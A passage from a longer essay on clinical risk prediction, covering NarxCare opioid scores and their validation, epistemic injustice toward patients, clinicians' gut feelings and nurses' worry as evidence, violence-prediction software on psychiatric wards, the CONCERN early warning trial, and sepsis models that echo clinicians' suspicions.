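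Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) works through a Narx Score for opioids. The program counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods of up to two years. It converts each count to a value from 0 to 99 by comparing it with other people in the state's database, then averages the four periods. The first two digits of the score are

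(prescribers + pharmacies + 3 × opioid dose + sedative dose + 2 × overlaps) / 8.

The third digit is the number of active prescriptions. In the company's example, the five values are 77, 61, 84, 0 and 57, which give 504 / 8 = 63. The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the score is 632.

A pet's medicines could enter this sum in several places at once, because the vet is another prescriber and the drugs add to the doses and overlaps. The values below are invented to show the effect:

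| Factor | Weight | Owner's prescriptions only | With the pets' prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 20 | 55 |
| Opioid dose | 3 | 60 | 70 |
| Sedative dose | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Overlaps | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| First two digits of score | | 34 | 64 |

The owner's score rises from the 340s to the 640s although the drugs she takes have not changed. In the state that Bamboo Health uses as its example, only about 1 per cent of people score 600 or more.

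The company warns that different patterns of use can produce the same score, and that it is "always necessary" to look at the prescriptions themselves. One of its example patients saw 17 prescribers in a year, perhaps only because his clinic's staff kept changing. None of the four examples involves an animal.

The Overdose Risk Score also runs from 000 to 999. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, it uses ten inputs, all from the prescription database. The company trained the original version on more than 5,000 overdose deaths in a Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, along with about 100 times as many patients who had not died of an overdose. Grouping its published figures gives:

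| Overdose Risk Score | Died of an overdose | Did not | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000–299 | 2,777 | 451,819 | 0.6% |
| 300–599 | 2,078 | 70,255 | 2.9% |
| 600–999 | 392 | 3,173 | 11% |

People with high scores were far more likely to have died, but 89 per cent of those who scored 600 or more had not died, and more than half of the deaths were among people who scored under 300. The company chose the ratio of deaths to survivors in its sample, so the share who died at a given score doesn't measure the real risk, which is probably lower. A doctor who took a high score as proof of danger and a low score as proof of safety would often be wrong in both cases.

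### What the score is for and how well it works

Bamboo Health says NarxCare should not be the sole justification for giving or refusing a drug. It also says the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose, although its 2023 overview calls the score an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found a similar conflict in earlier documents. Marketing material said the score was only for raising awareness, while user guides recommended actions for particular scores.

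The company reports a positive predictive value of 75 per cent for the original version, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. The explanation seems to be the mix of patients it assumed. Sensitivity was 57 per cent and specificity 81 per cent, and these produce a positive predictive value of 75 per cent only if half the patients die of an overdose:

0.57 × 0.5 / (0.57 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 0.5) = 0.75.

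If one patient in 100 dies, the same score has a positive predictive value of about 3 per cent.

Bamboo Health also tested the score on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients in a second state. Sensitivity was 63 per cent and specificity 41 per cent, so a flag multiplied the odds of death by only 1.07 (0.63 divided by 0.59), which gave a doctor almost no information. The company cautions that the sample was small and that illegal opioids, which the databases do not record, had become a much larger cause of death. It has since developed a second version that it says performs better. Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *PMP Changes* (2023) announced a new model for Texas from September 2023.

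Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, tried to rebuild the score from its published description. Their models had positive predictive values between 1 and 32 per cent. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or made an error in preparing its data, but the mix of patients could explain much of the gap. About 1 per cent of patients had the outcome in one of their datasets, and about 11 per cent in the other. At those rates, the sensitivity and specificity that Bamboo Health reports would give positive predictive values of about 3 and 27 per cent. The results show how misleading the 75 per cent would be to a doctor in an ordinary clinic, but they cannot show that the real score is worse than the company says, because Wang and colleagues also had to predict different outcomes, such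 as treatment for opioid addiction.

Other researchers have found some value in the scores. Bamboo Health (2021) publicised a government-funded study that compared Narx Scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire and found the scores useful for initial screening. Gerald Cochran, who led the study, said in a Bamboo Health (2022) summary that nobody outside the company had tested how the scores related to other signs of opioid risk before. McElfresh and colleagues describe three studies of the Overdose Risk Score in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. These found that the score was somewhat predictive and about as good as simpler warning signs.

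A screening score can help doctors decide which patients to ask about their medicines without improving those patients' outcomes. McElfresh and colleagues found no study of whether patients do better when their doctors have NarxCare scores. Two years later, the review *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* (2025) still found no evidence that NarxCare was safe or reduced overdose deaths. McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at risk of overdose or suicide. STORM's developers tested it on more than a million patients, and researchers have run randomised studies of its effects on care.

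### Where NarxCare stands now

Bamboo Health (2025) still lists the program under the same name among its products for governments, and the company says in its current FAQ that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 52 of the 54 American monitoring programs. The higher count may include the many states that buy only their database from Bamboo Health. *Clinicians’ Perspective on NarxCare* (Buonora et al., 2023) reports that clinicians see Narx Scores in prominent places, such as beside a patient's height, weight and allergies. A doctor could easily mistake a number in that position for a measurement of the patient.

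The program's legal position is unsettled. Wang and colleagues write that tools like NarxCare fall outside the FDA's definition of medical-device software and so avoid FDA review before sale. But they also cite FDA guidance that treats software giving a risk score for a disease or condition as a device needing oversight. State law often requires doctors and pharmacists to check the prescription database before supplying a controlled drug, and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) says that viewing the records through NarxCare satisfies this duty. The duty to check the records does not require doctors or pharmacists to refuse patients with high scores.

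### Believed less than the evidence warrants

Pozzi argues that such scores can cause testimonial injustice, in which a person is believed less than the evidence warrants. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term, used it for cases where the listener is prejudiced about the speaker's social identity, as when a doctor takes a woman's pain less seriously because he thinks women exaggerate.

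Pozzi starts from how doctors decide whom to believe. A patient's honesty hardly matters when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but with chronic pain her word may be the main evidence. The doctor therefore looks for "markers of trustworthiness", signs that a speaker is honest and knows what she is talking about. Pozzi thinks doctors use the risk score as such a marker, so a high score counts against whatever the patient says, including her explanation of why the score is wrong.

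Pozzi cites interviews in which one doctor called checking the database "a cat and mouse thing" and hid the checks from patients. Another would confront patients who seemed to be lying and refuse them a prescription. In another study, clinicians who saw a worrying record for a new patient said they declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable. This research concerned prescription databases in general, so it does not show how much the scores add to doctors' suspicion.

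She gives two main reasons why a score is a bad marker. First, it rests on correlations across a population, which a doctor should not apply to one patient without considering her circumstances. Second, doctors could not examine how the program weighed its inputs. The first reason is sound if it means that the score is a starting point, as the trial figures were for the eye-screening result. A simpler objection is that being exposed to drugs does not make a patient dishonest. Bamboo Health itself says that a patient who takes large doses exactly as the guidelines recommend, from one doctor and one pharmacy, will have a score in the middle of the range.

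The second reason is weaker now, because the company published the weights behind the Narx Scores in September 2023, eight months after both of Pozzi's papers appeared. Pozzi also relied on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's claim that the scores draw on criminal records and histories of sexual abuse, which would raise the scores of racial minorities and women in particular. Bamboo Health says that NarxCare has never contained either, and that its analytics leave out race, insurance and payment method. If so, one link between the score and the kind of prejudice Fricker describes is missing, but another remains, because people with complicated illnesses see more doctors and having more prescribers raises a Narx Score. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of whether the Overdose Risk Score works equally well for different groups.

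Doctors disbelieved patients long before they had software, and Pozzi accepts that human judgements can be just as biased. She argues that a misleading score still does more harm because, like an error by the eye-screening program, it follows the patient from one doctor to the next. Kathryn's experience with later doctors fits this argument.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on Pozzi's argument, some of which extended it, and she answered them in *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023). The response, reprinted in Pozzi (2024), *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, has a section headed "More than automation bias". Automation bias is a mistake in the doctor's reasoning, while testimonial injustice is a wrong done to the patient. In the same book, Pozzi describes a doctor who believes a score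 over a patient by default, and holds that this is a problem whether or not the score is accurate. Clifford likewise would not excuse the doctor just because the score happened to be right.

Pozzi allows doctors to disregard what a patient says when they have good reasons for doubt. Whether Kathryn suffered a testimonial injustice therefore depends on how her doctors treated her account, and at the hospital they do not seem to have asked for one. Pozzi also sees a hermeneutical injustice here, which is Fricker's term for lacking the shared concepts to understand or communicate one's own experience. But Kathryn seems to have lacked information more than concepts. If someone had told her what the score was and which prescriptions it was based on, she could have explained the prescriptions.

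### Reasons for a doctor to be careful

More than 106,000 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2021, and most of the deaths involved an opioid, according to McElfresh and colleagues. In Ohio, 26 per cent of people who died of an overdose in 2022 had received a controlled drug on prescription in the previous 60 days, according to Ohio Board of Pharmacy figures cited by Bamboo Health. The prescribed drug may not have killed them, but each had recently dealt with a clinician who might have noticed the danger. At least 32 per cent of those who died of an unintentional overdose had survived an earlier one. The Overdose Risk Score does not take earlier overdoses into account, but a doctor can ask about them.

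Pozzi thinks doctors comply with the scores partly because they could lose their licences if they are labelled overprescribers. The psychiatrist Andrew Kolodny disputes that fear of drug enforcement caused the fall in opioid prescriptions. He told UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* that doctors were realising "we've made a terrible mistake". The same article describes a patient named Adams, whose doctor said he could not prescribe for her because of NarxCare. Caution can also go too far, and *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* (2026) notes that blanket limits on opioids raised concern about untreated pain.

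Some patients mislead their doctors to get drugs, and a database can reveal prescriptions that a patient hasn't mentioned. But doctors would not necessarily be fairer without the database. Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, and a study by Trawalter and colleagues that links the undertreatment of Black patients to false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. A doctor who ignored the score and relied on her own impression of Kathryn might still have refused her.

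### What compassion gives a reason to do

A doctor who felt compassion for Kathryn would have been reluctant to send her home in pain. That feeling would have been a reason to find out more, but not evidence that the score was wrong, because someone who misuses opioids can also be in severe pain and just as distressed. A wrong refusal would hurt Kathryn badly, while asking her about the prescriptions would take a few minutes and harm nobody, so the question was worth asking even if it was unlikely to reveal a mistake.

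Pozzi and Durán argue in *From ethics to epistemology and back again* (2024) that the ethical features of a case partly determine what a doctor should believe. This is plausible if it means a doctor should check a score more carefully when a mistake would cause great suffering. But the risk of suffering does not make the patient's explanation more likely to be true.

The doctor also has to decide how far to trust the patient's answer. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with very high scores misuse their drugs, and that all 100 deny it. By Goldman's test the denial is no evidence, because the doctor would have heard it either way. The answer to a more specific question can be better evidence. If seven of the 70 honest patients say that some of the drugs were for a pet, and one of the other 30 says so falsely, then seven out of eight people who give this answer are telling the truth. The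 doctor can phone the vet to check. If the vet confirms the answer, the doctor's reason to doubt the score is this fact about the patient's situation, even though she asked out of compassion.

Compassion is also uneven. A doctor may feel more of it for a polite, articulate patient than for one who is angry or withdrawn, regardless of what either has been prescribed. A hospital can reduce this unfairness by having staff ask every patient with a high score the same questions.

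If the answers had confirmed that Kathryn was at high risk of an overdose, she would still have been in pain. The doctor might then have prescribed a smaller supply, added naloxone (which reverses opioid overdoses), or referred her to a pain specialist. Durán and Jongsma's distinction between accepting a prediction and acting on it applies here too, because even a correct score would not have justified sending her away without an explanation.

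### The check that nobody seems to have made

The likely mistake was easy to find. A NarxCare report can list each prescription with its prescriber, and hovering over the prescriber shows a full name and address. A doctor could have gone through the list with Kathryn and asked who had prescribed each drug and what it was for. Kathryn would have recognised a vet's name even if the doctor did not.

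Pozzi and Durán say that doctors are in no position to determine whether a high score is justified. That is too strong for this case, because a doctor who cannot reproduce the exact number may still discover that some of the drugs counted toward it were for an animal. This takes no more technical knowledge than Goldman's listener needs to notice a blindfold.

The same point limits how far another of Pozzi's ideas applies. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) describe doctors who are morally obliged to comply with a system's output because they cannot critically assess it on the spot and so could not justify the risk of ignoring it. They call this harmful epistemic dependence and propose to address it by redesigning the setting in which doctors work. A sepsis alert for a patient whom nobody has time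 to examine might create such dependence. But Kathryn was in hospital for a couple of days, long enough for someone to read a list with her. Fear of losing their licence could also make doctors comply, but it would not morally oblige them to refuse the patient.

The hospital doctor could have made the check before discharging her. The gynaecologist has less excuse, since ending a patient's care is rarely urgent and a specialist would know how painful endometriosis can be. A pharmacist with access to the report could have asked Kathryn the same question or phoned the vet. If they relied on the score without looking at the prescriptions, they were careless given what they could have known at the time, even if the pets turned out to be irrelevant. This would not prove blind trust, because any of them might have changed their decision on hearing about the animals. A later doctor who heard Kathryn's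 explanation, had no other reason for doubt and still refused her because of the score would come much closer to blind trust.

Kathryn could not easily have corrected the record herself. Bamboo Health tells patients who find incorrect data to contact the state's database administrator. But if a pharmacy had dispensed the drugs under her name, the administrator might have found nothing to correct. The state and the company could prevent the problem by marking veterinary prescriptions and leaving them out of the owner's score. The report should probably still show these prescriptions, because an owner can misuse a pet's opioids, and a doctor may have good reason to ask how she stores them.

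## A feeling that something is wrong

Worry is partly a prediction, unlike the compassion a doctor might have felt for Kathryn. A nurse who worries about a patient expects him to get worse, and may be right or wrong. Researchers can therefore test worry much as they test software, by recording it in advance and counting how often serious illness follows.

### Gut feelings about sick children

In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders recorded two judgements about each of 3,890 children with a recent illness. "Clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious, given the child's history, appearance and examination. "Gut feeling" was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. The doctors recorded both at the end of the visit, before any test results. A panel that had not seen these judgements later decided which children had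 a serious infection, defined as one that kept them in hospital for at least 24 hours.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, looked at the 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Share with serious infection |
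|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 4.3% |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 0.12% |

For a gut feeling, the likelihood ratio (the number by which it multiplies the odds of serious infection) is

(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) ≈ 25.5.

Before taking the doctor's feeling into account, the odds of serious infection are 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. The feeling multiplies those odds by 25.5, giving 1 to 22, a probability of 4.3 per cent. By comparison, a flag from Epic's second sepsis model at Michigan multiplies the odds by about 3.5.

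Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two of the six missed cases, but would also have led to 44 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action. A 4.3 per cent risk is above the 2 per cent threshold for a blood test in the earlier invented example, but far too low for a treatment with serious side effects. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and carefully worded advice to the parents in case the child gets worse.

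The figure of 25.5 is based on two children, so it is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, which puts the risk for a child who prompts a gut feeling between about 1.4 and 13 per cent.

The absence of a gut feeling was much less informative. It multiplied the odds of serious infection by only 0.68, because the doctors had felt nothing about four of the six children. If the same ratio held for hospital patients, which nobody has shown, a nurse's lack of worry would lower the risk after a Michigan sepsis alert from 13 per cent to about 9 per cent. On these figures, worry is much stronger evidence against a reassuring result than a lack of worry is against an alarming one. Feeling reassured may be more informative than simply not feeling worried. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, found that a doctor's impression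 that the illness was self-limiting predicted that the child had no serious bacterial infection. Alarm had limited value in that study, especially when it came from doctors still in training.

Some of the Flemish doctors' unease came from the parents. When parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds of a gut feeling rose about 36-fold. The researchers had told the doctors that a parent's unusual anxiety might prompt such a feeling, which may have strengthened the link. But doctors have good reason to take notice, because parents know how their child normally cries and plays. A gut feeling can therefore include a judgement about context that the doctor has not yet put into words.

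Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Nine of the children with serious infections were not sent to hospital at the first visit, and the doctor had felt uneasy about four of them. One was a three-year-old who had been ill for five hours and was inconsolable, with an unusual cry. The doctor recorded a gut feeling but diagnosed a viral illness and did not refer the child, who had pneumonia. The diagnosis was not careless, because a virus was the more likely explanation at the time. The unease was still a reason to arrange for the child to be seen again, and if the doctor told the parents when to come back, that was probably enough.

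### When the signs already explain the feeling

A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), found little value in gut feelings. It covered 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. Doctors and nurse practitioners had a feeling that something was wrong in 20 per cent of cases. Of these children, 1.8 per cent went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

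Even this small effect almost disappeared when the researchers took account of other facts about the child, such as age, wheezing and recession, in which the chest wall draws in with each breath. The clinicians had probably felt uneasy because they had noticed these signs. A clinician who has already counted the signs should therefore multiply the odds only by what the feeling adds to them:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(signs) × LR(feeling, given the signs).

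The last factor was close to 1 in the English study but seems to have been large in the Flemish study, because the doctors there had examined the children and found nothing serious before they considered their feelings.

The two studies also measured different things. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling for one child in five, and the Flemish doctors for 3 per cent. Many of the English clinicians seem to have used the term for any child who was clearly ill. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children who had seemed mildly ill, they still found no clear link with admission, although there were too few such cases to rule one out. The English study also used a broader outcome, counting any hospital admission for a chest infection.

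The feeling had a large effect on treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children who made them uneasy and to 26 per cent of the others. Some of this difference reflects how ill the children were, but after the researchers adjusted for that, the odds of a prescription were still nearly six times as high when the clinician had a gut feeling. Antibiotics may have kept some of these children out of hospital and so made the feeling seem less useful than it was, though Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence that antibiotics seldom prevent admission.

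### Nurses' worry

Nurses spend more time with patients than doctors do and may notice a change sooner. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses on four wards rated each patient's potential to deteriorate on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again whenever their concern grew. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) found that these ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours, based on 31,159 patient-shifts and 169 outcome events. They also tracked transfers to intensive care, but these are harder to interpret because a nurse's worry may itself bring about the transfer.

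Recording the worry in advance was an important improvement on earlier research. The review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often described worry before a patient's vital signs changed, but all the evidence was retrospective. A nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried than she was. A study that starts from patients who deteriorated also can't show how often nurses worried about patients who were fine.

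According to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), hospital early warning systems often let a nurse call for help because she is worried, even when other signs are normal, although what counts as worry is not always clear. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical patients wearing sensors, found that a checklist of nurses' worries could help identify those with complications. The researchers recommend that nurses keep assessing such patients themselves, partly so that staff do not rely too heavily on the sensors.

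### How an emotion can be a reason

A feeling can make a person curious, which these studies overlook when they treat it like a test result. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions shape what people notice and which questions they pursue. Without them, a person would have no way to choose among the endless facts she could consider. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady added that an emotion keeps a person's attention on its object and so drives her to look for reasons that would show whether the emotion fits. On his view, the feeling is at best a temporary stand-in for those reasons.

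Brady's account fits a doctor who feels uneasy, counts the child's breaths again and finds that they are too fast. The fast breathing is then her evidence, and she should not treat her unease as a further reason. The account seems too strict for a doctor who checks again and finds nothing. If her feelings have usually been right, her unease is still some evidence of illness, just as the result of an accurate test would be even if no one could explain how the test worked.

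Sympathy helps with a different part of the decision. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a paper on medical AI, starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that people have an indirect duty to cultivate sympathetic feelings and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves pain. The claim is puzzling because Kant also held that a moral person acts from duty, not feeling. The paper follows the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who reads Kant as treating emotions as "modes of attention". On this reading, a person has a duty to help but may need sympathy to notice who needs help and what would help them.

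The paper then applies this to how a doctor decides which diagnoses or treatments to consider, and which to investigate or try first. Both choices depend on how bad a particular mistake would be for this patient. A drug that causes a slight tremor may be acceptable to most people but ruinous for a violinist. In the treatment threshold used for the sepsis alerts, sympathy helps a doctor estimate the benefit B and the harm H, while worry bears on the probability p. The paper argues that medical AI cannot understand such interests from the patient's point of view, and that physicians therefore need to supervise it closely.

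A doctor could get much of the same information by asking a patient what matters to him, and software could record the answer too. But she has to think to ask, and she may misjudge how much weight the answer deserves if she cannot imagine being in his place.

Critics also say that sympathy is biased. The paper cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who note that people empathise more readily with those close or similar to them. It replies that Kant's duty applies especially to people we would rather avoid, and requires a deliberate effort to correct the bias. This is a good answer to anyone who would do without sympathy altogether, but it doesn't show that a doctor with a full waiting room will make the effort, or that the effort will succeed.

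### When a feeling deserves weight

An emotion is an appropriate guide if it fits the facts the person has, was trained by reliable feedback, and would change if she learned it was mistaken. Worry about a drowsy, silent toddler fits the facts even if he is running about the next morning.

Turnbull and colleagues say that poor or absent feedback produces poor intuition, so experience alone is not enough. A family doctor who sends a child home, for example, may never hear what happened. More experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often in Turnbull's study and less often in the Flemish one, but neither study found their feelings to be more accurate. The Flemish doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling about a child with diarrhoea, although it can be a sign of sepsis. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that some doctors misunderstand the symptom, though others may have already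 taken it into account in their clinical impression.

A recent bad case can distort a well-trained feeling. Suppose a doctor's gut feelings were as accurate as those in the Flemish study until she missed a case of meningitis last week. She now feels uneasy about two-thirds of seriously ill children and about one in five of the rest. The likelihood ratio of her unease has fallen from 25.5 to about 3.3, so a child who makes her uneasy has a roughly 0.6 per cent risk of serious illness instead of 4.3 per cent. The feeling may be as strong as before, or stronger. She is not at fault for being frightened, but she can ask whether anything about the child in front of her worries her apart from the memory of the case she missed.

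Hanhart and Zohar describe an exercise called deliberate reflection, in which a clinician reviews which features of a case support her leading diagnosis and which count against it. This exercise has repeatedly improved diagnosis. A doctor who feels uneasy can use it to find out what caused the feeling, though if she is frightened, she may find that nothing in the present case caused it.

Bias can also make clinicians worry too little about some patients. A doctor who shares no language with a mother, or has never met her, may not realise that she is unusually anxious. If clinicians feel less for patients who are unlike them, their lack of worry is weaker evidence that those patients are well. A hospital that relied on staff to notice when a reassuring score was wrong would then protect some patients better than others.

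Clinicians can also trust their own feelings blindly. In *Redefining intelligence*, the anthropologist van Voorst (2025) describes a cardiologist whose software marked high-risk patients in red for a phone call that morning. The cardiologist did not necessarily call them, and spoke of negotiating with "my digital colleague" until they reached a sound decision. That could be good contextual judgement, but it would be blind trust in intuition if learning what happened to the patients who weren't called could never change how the cardiologist decided.

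### Predicting violence on two psychiatric wards

On a psychiatric ward, acting on a mistaken alarm can harm the patient directly. From July to October 2022, a Dutch hospital tested software for predicting violence in two acute clinics, where nurses may respond to aggression by putting a patient in an isolation cell or sedating them by force. *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise* (Egher, Carboni and Wehrens, 2025) draws on Carboni's observations there. The hospital's developers had trained the software on clinical notes and reports of violent incidents from 2017 to 2019 to identify words that tended to precede an incident. Each day it searched the current notes for these words and gave every patient a risk score between 0 and 1.

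The nurses thought the same warning sign could mean different things in different patients. A raised voice might be a sign of aggression in one person and low blood sugar in another. They compared a patient's behaviour with what was normal for him and asked what had provoked it, such as a visit or a change of staff. Some signs were hard to put into words, so the nurses showed them to each other by imitating a patient's face or movements. Software that read only the written notes would not receive information like this.

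They also used their own emotions. A nurse had to stay calm and sympathetic while sensing when to be stricter, and her reaction to a patient could help her recognise what he was feeling. This sometimes let the nurses leave patients to settle by themselves. A score of 0.8 doesn't show how uncertain the meaning of the shouting is. Unless a nurse asks why a man is shouting, she may isolate him when he needed something to eat, which for him would amount to punishment. Egher and colleagues expect ready-made scores to make it harder for nurses to disregard signs that the circumstances explain.

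The pilot did not really test this, because the nurses kept the scores out of handovers and discussions of treatment. Some nurses were curious and tried to guess a patient's score or work out how their own wording affected it. The nurses had not opposed the software at first, because the hospital hoped it would eventually replace risk forms that they found burdensome. Egher and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of the nurses with that of the software, so the nurses' doubts may sometimes have been mistaken. Doubt is also risky on such a ward, because a nurse or another patient may be injured if the nurse wrongly dismisses a threat.

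Nurses and software both get poor feedback here. A nurse who does not isolate an agitated patient soon learns whether he becomes violent. If she isolates him, she never finds out whether he would have calmed down anyway, so she can't tell when she has been too cautious, and her fear goes uncorrected.

A high score could also lead to higher scores later. In one clinic, all staff saw a spreadsheet that ranked patients by risk. A nurse who saw a man near the top might watch him more closely and write more about his agitation, and those words could raise his score the next day. The other clinic sent the scores only to the psychiatrist and the clinic's coordinator, to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy.

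### Software that reads nurses' concern

The Dutch software picked up nurses' judgements from their choice of words. CONCERN, the early warning system mentioned with the sepsis alerts, picks up nurses' judgements on purpose, from how they monitor patients and keep records. A nurse who worries about a patient checks him more often, at unusual hours, and writes more than the rules require. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at two in the morning. A request for the count at that hour is informative whatever the result.

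According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the model behind CONCERN, nurses' concerns often go unread because they are spread throughout the electronic record, where other staff rarely look. When records were on paper, a nurse could circle a value in red. CONCERN turns the pattern of a nurse's charting into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. It updates the icon every hour, and doctors and nurses can open it to see what the colour is based on.

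In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system in four American hospitals. They randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual, then followed 60,893 hospital stays.

| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
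| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk |

With CONCERN, 0.55 per cent of patients died, compared with 0.95 per cent without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The extra transfers are consistent with staff noticing deteriorating patients sooner and moving them in time.

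The extra transfers also complicate the count of deaths. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so the totals leave out anyone who died after an unplanned transfer. More transfers could therefore make deaths seem rarer than they were. But given the sizes of the groups, CONCERN patients had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths than expected under usual care. Even if all 58 had died, most of the difference in deaths would remain. The trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic in two urban health systems in the north-eastern United States, and nurses elsewhere may chart differently.

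The result supports the view that nurses' concern contains information that hospitals fail to act on. It also means that a doctor who has not spoken to the nurse learns much more from a red icon than the nurse whose own checks turned it red. The doctor learns that somebody may be worried, but the nurse would be wrong to conclude that a machine had independently confirmed her fear.

### Counting one suspicion twice

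A model's predictions can reflect clinicians' suspicions without anyone intending it. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures, lactate tests, fluids and antibiotics. These orders go into the same electronic record that a sepsis model uses, and antibiotics were among the inputs to Epic's first model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well that model performed before anyone had placed such an order. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis.

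| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its alerts were right about 5 per cent of the time, roughly as often as if it had picked patients at random. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition.

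Part of the decline is expected, because a model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. When they removed the later predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model depended partly on clinicians' behaviour. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the Epic model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

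Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. The model could have such an effect even if it only repeated clinicians' suspicions, because an alert may remind a busy team to follow one up. The Massachusetts study found that Epic's second model also ranked patients less well before the first lactate test, though it remained well above chance.

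The way researchers define sepsis adds to the problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started them seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis that many developers use to train their models. A model can therefore predict the official onset of sepsis quite accurately and still alert doctors after a good doctor would have started treatment.

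A doctor who forgets this may count her own suspicion twice. Suppose that a patient has a 5 per cent chance of sepsis, that her suspicion multiplies the odds by 4, and that an alert usually multiplies them by 3.5. If the two are independent, the odds become

1/19 × 4 × 3.5 = 14/19,

which is a probability of 42 per cent. If the alert went off only because she had ordered a blood culture, it adds nothing, and the odds are

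1/19 × 4 = 4/19,

or 17 per cent. Most real alerts will lie somewhere in between, since they also respond to the patient's pulse and temperature. An alert that merely follows the doctor's orders is like Goldman's expert who believes whatever another expert believes. The doctor can often tell whether this has happened by checking whether the alert came before her order or after it.

Reassuring scores have the same problem. If a model's score depends mainly on what clinicians do, a low score may mean only that nobody has yet acted on a worry. A nurse who is the first to feel that something is wrong should not treat that score as independent evidence against her concern.

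## Doctors who overrule a more accurate predictor

A nurse who is the first to worry about a patient may have good reason to doubt a reassuring score. But many people who overrule a machine are wrong to do so, and their mistakes matter most when the machine is more accurate than they are.

### Doctors who scored lower than the model they could consult

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their usual reference sources. The six cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers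 without knowing which group each doctor was in.

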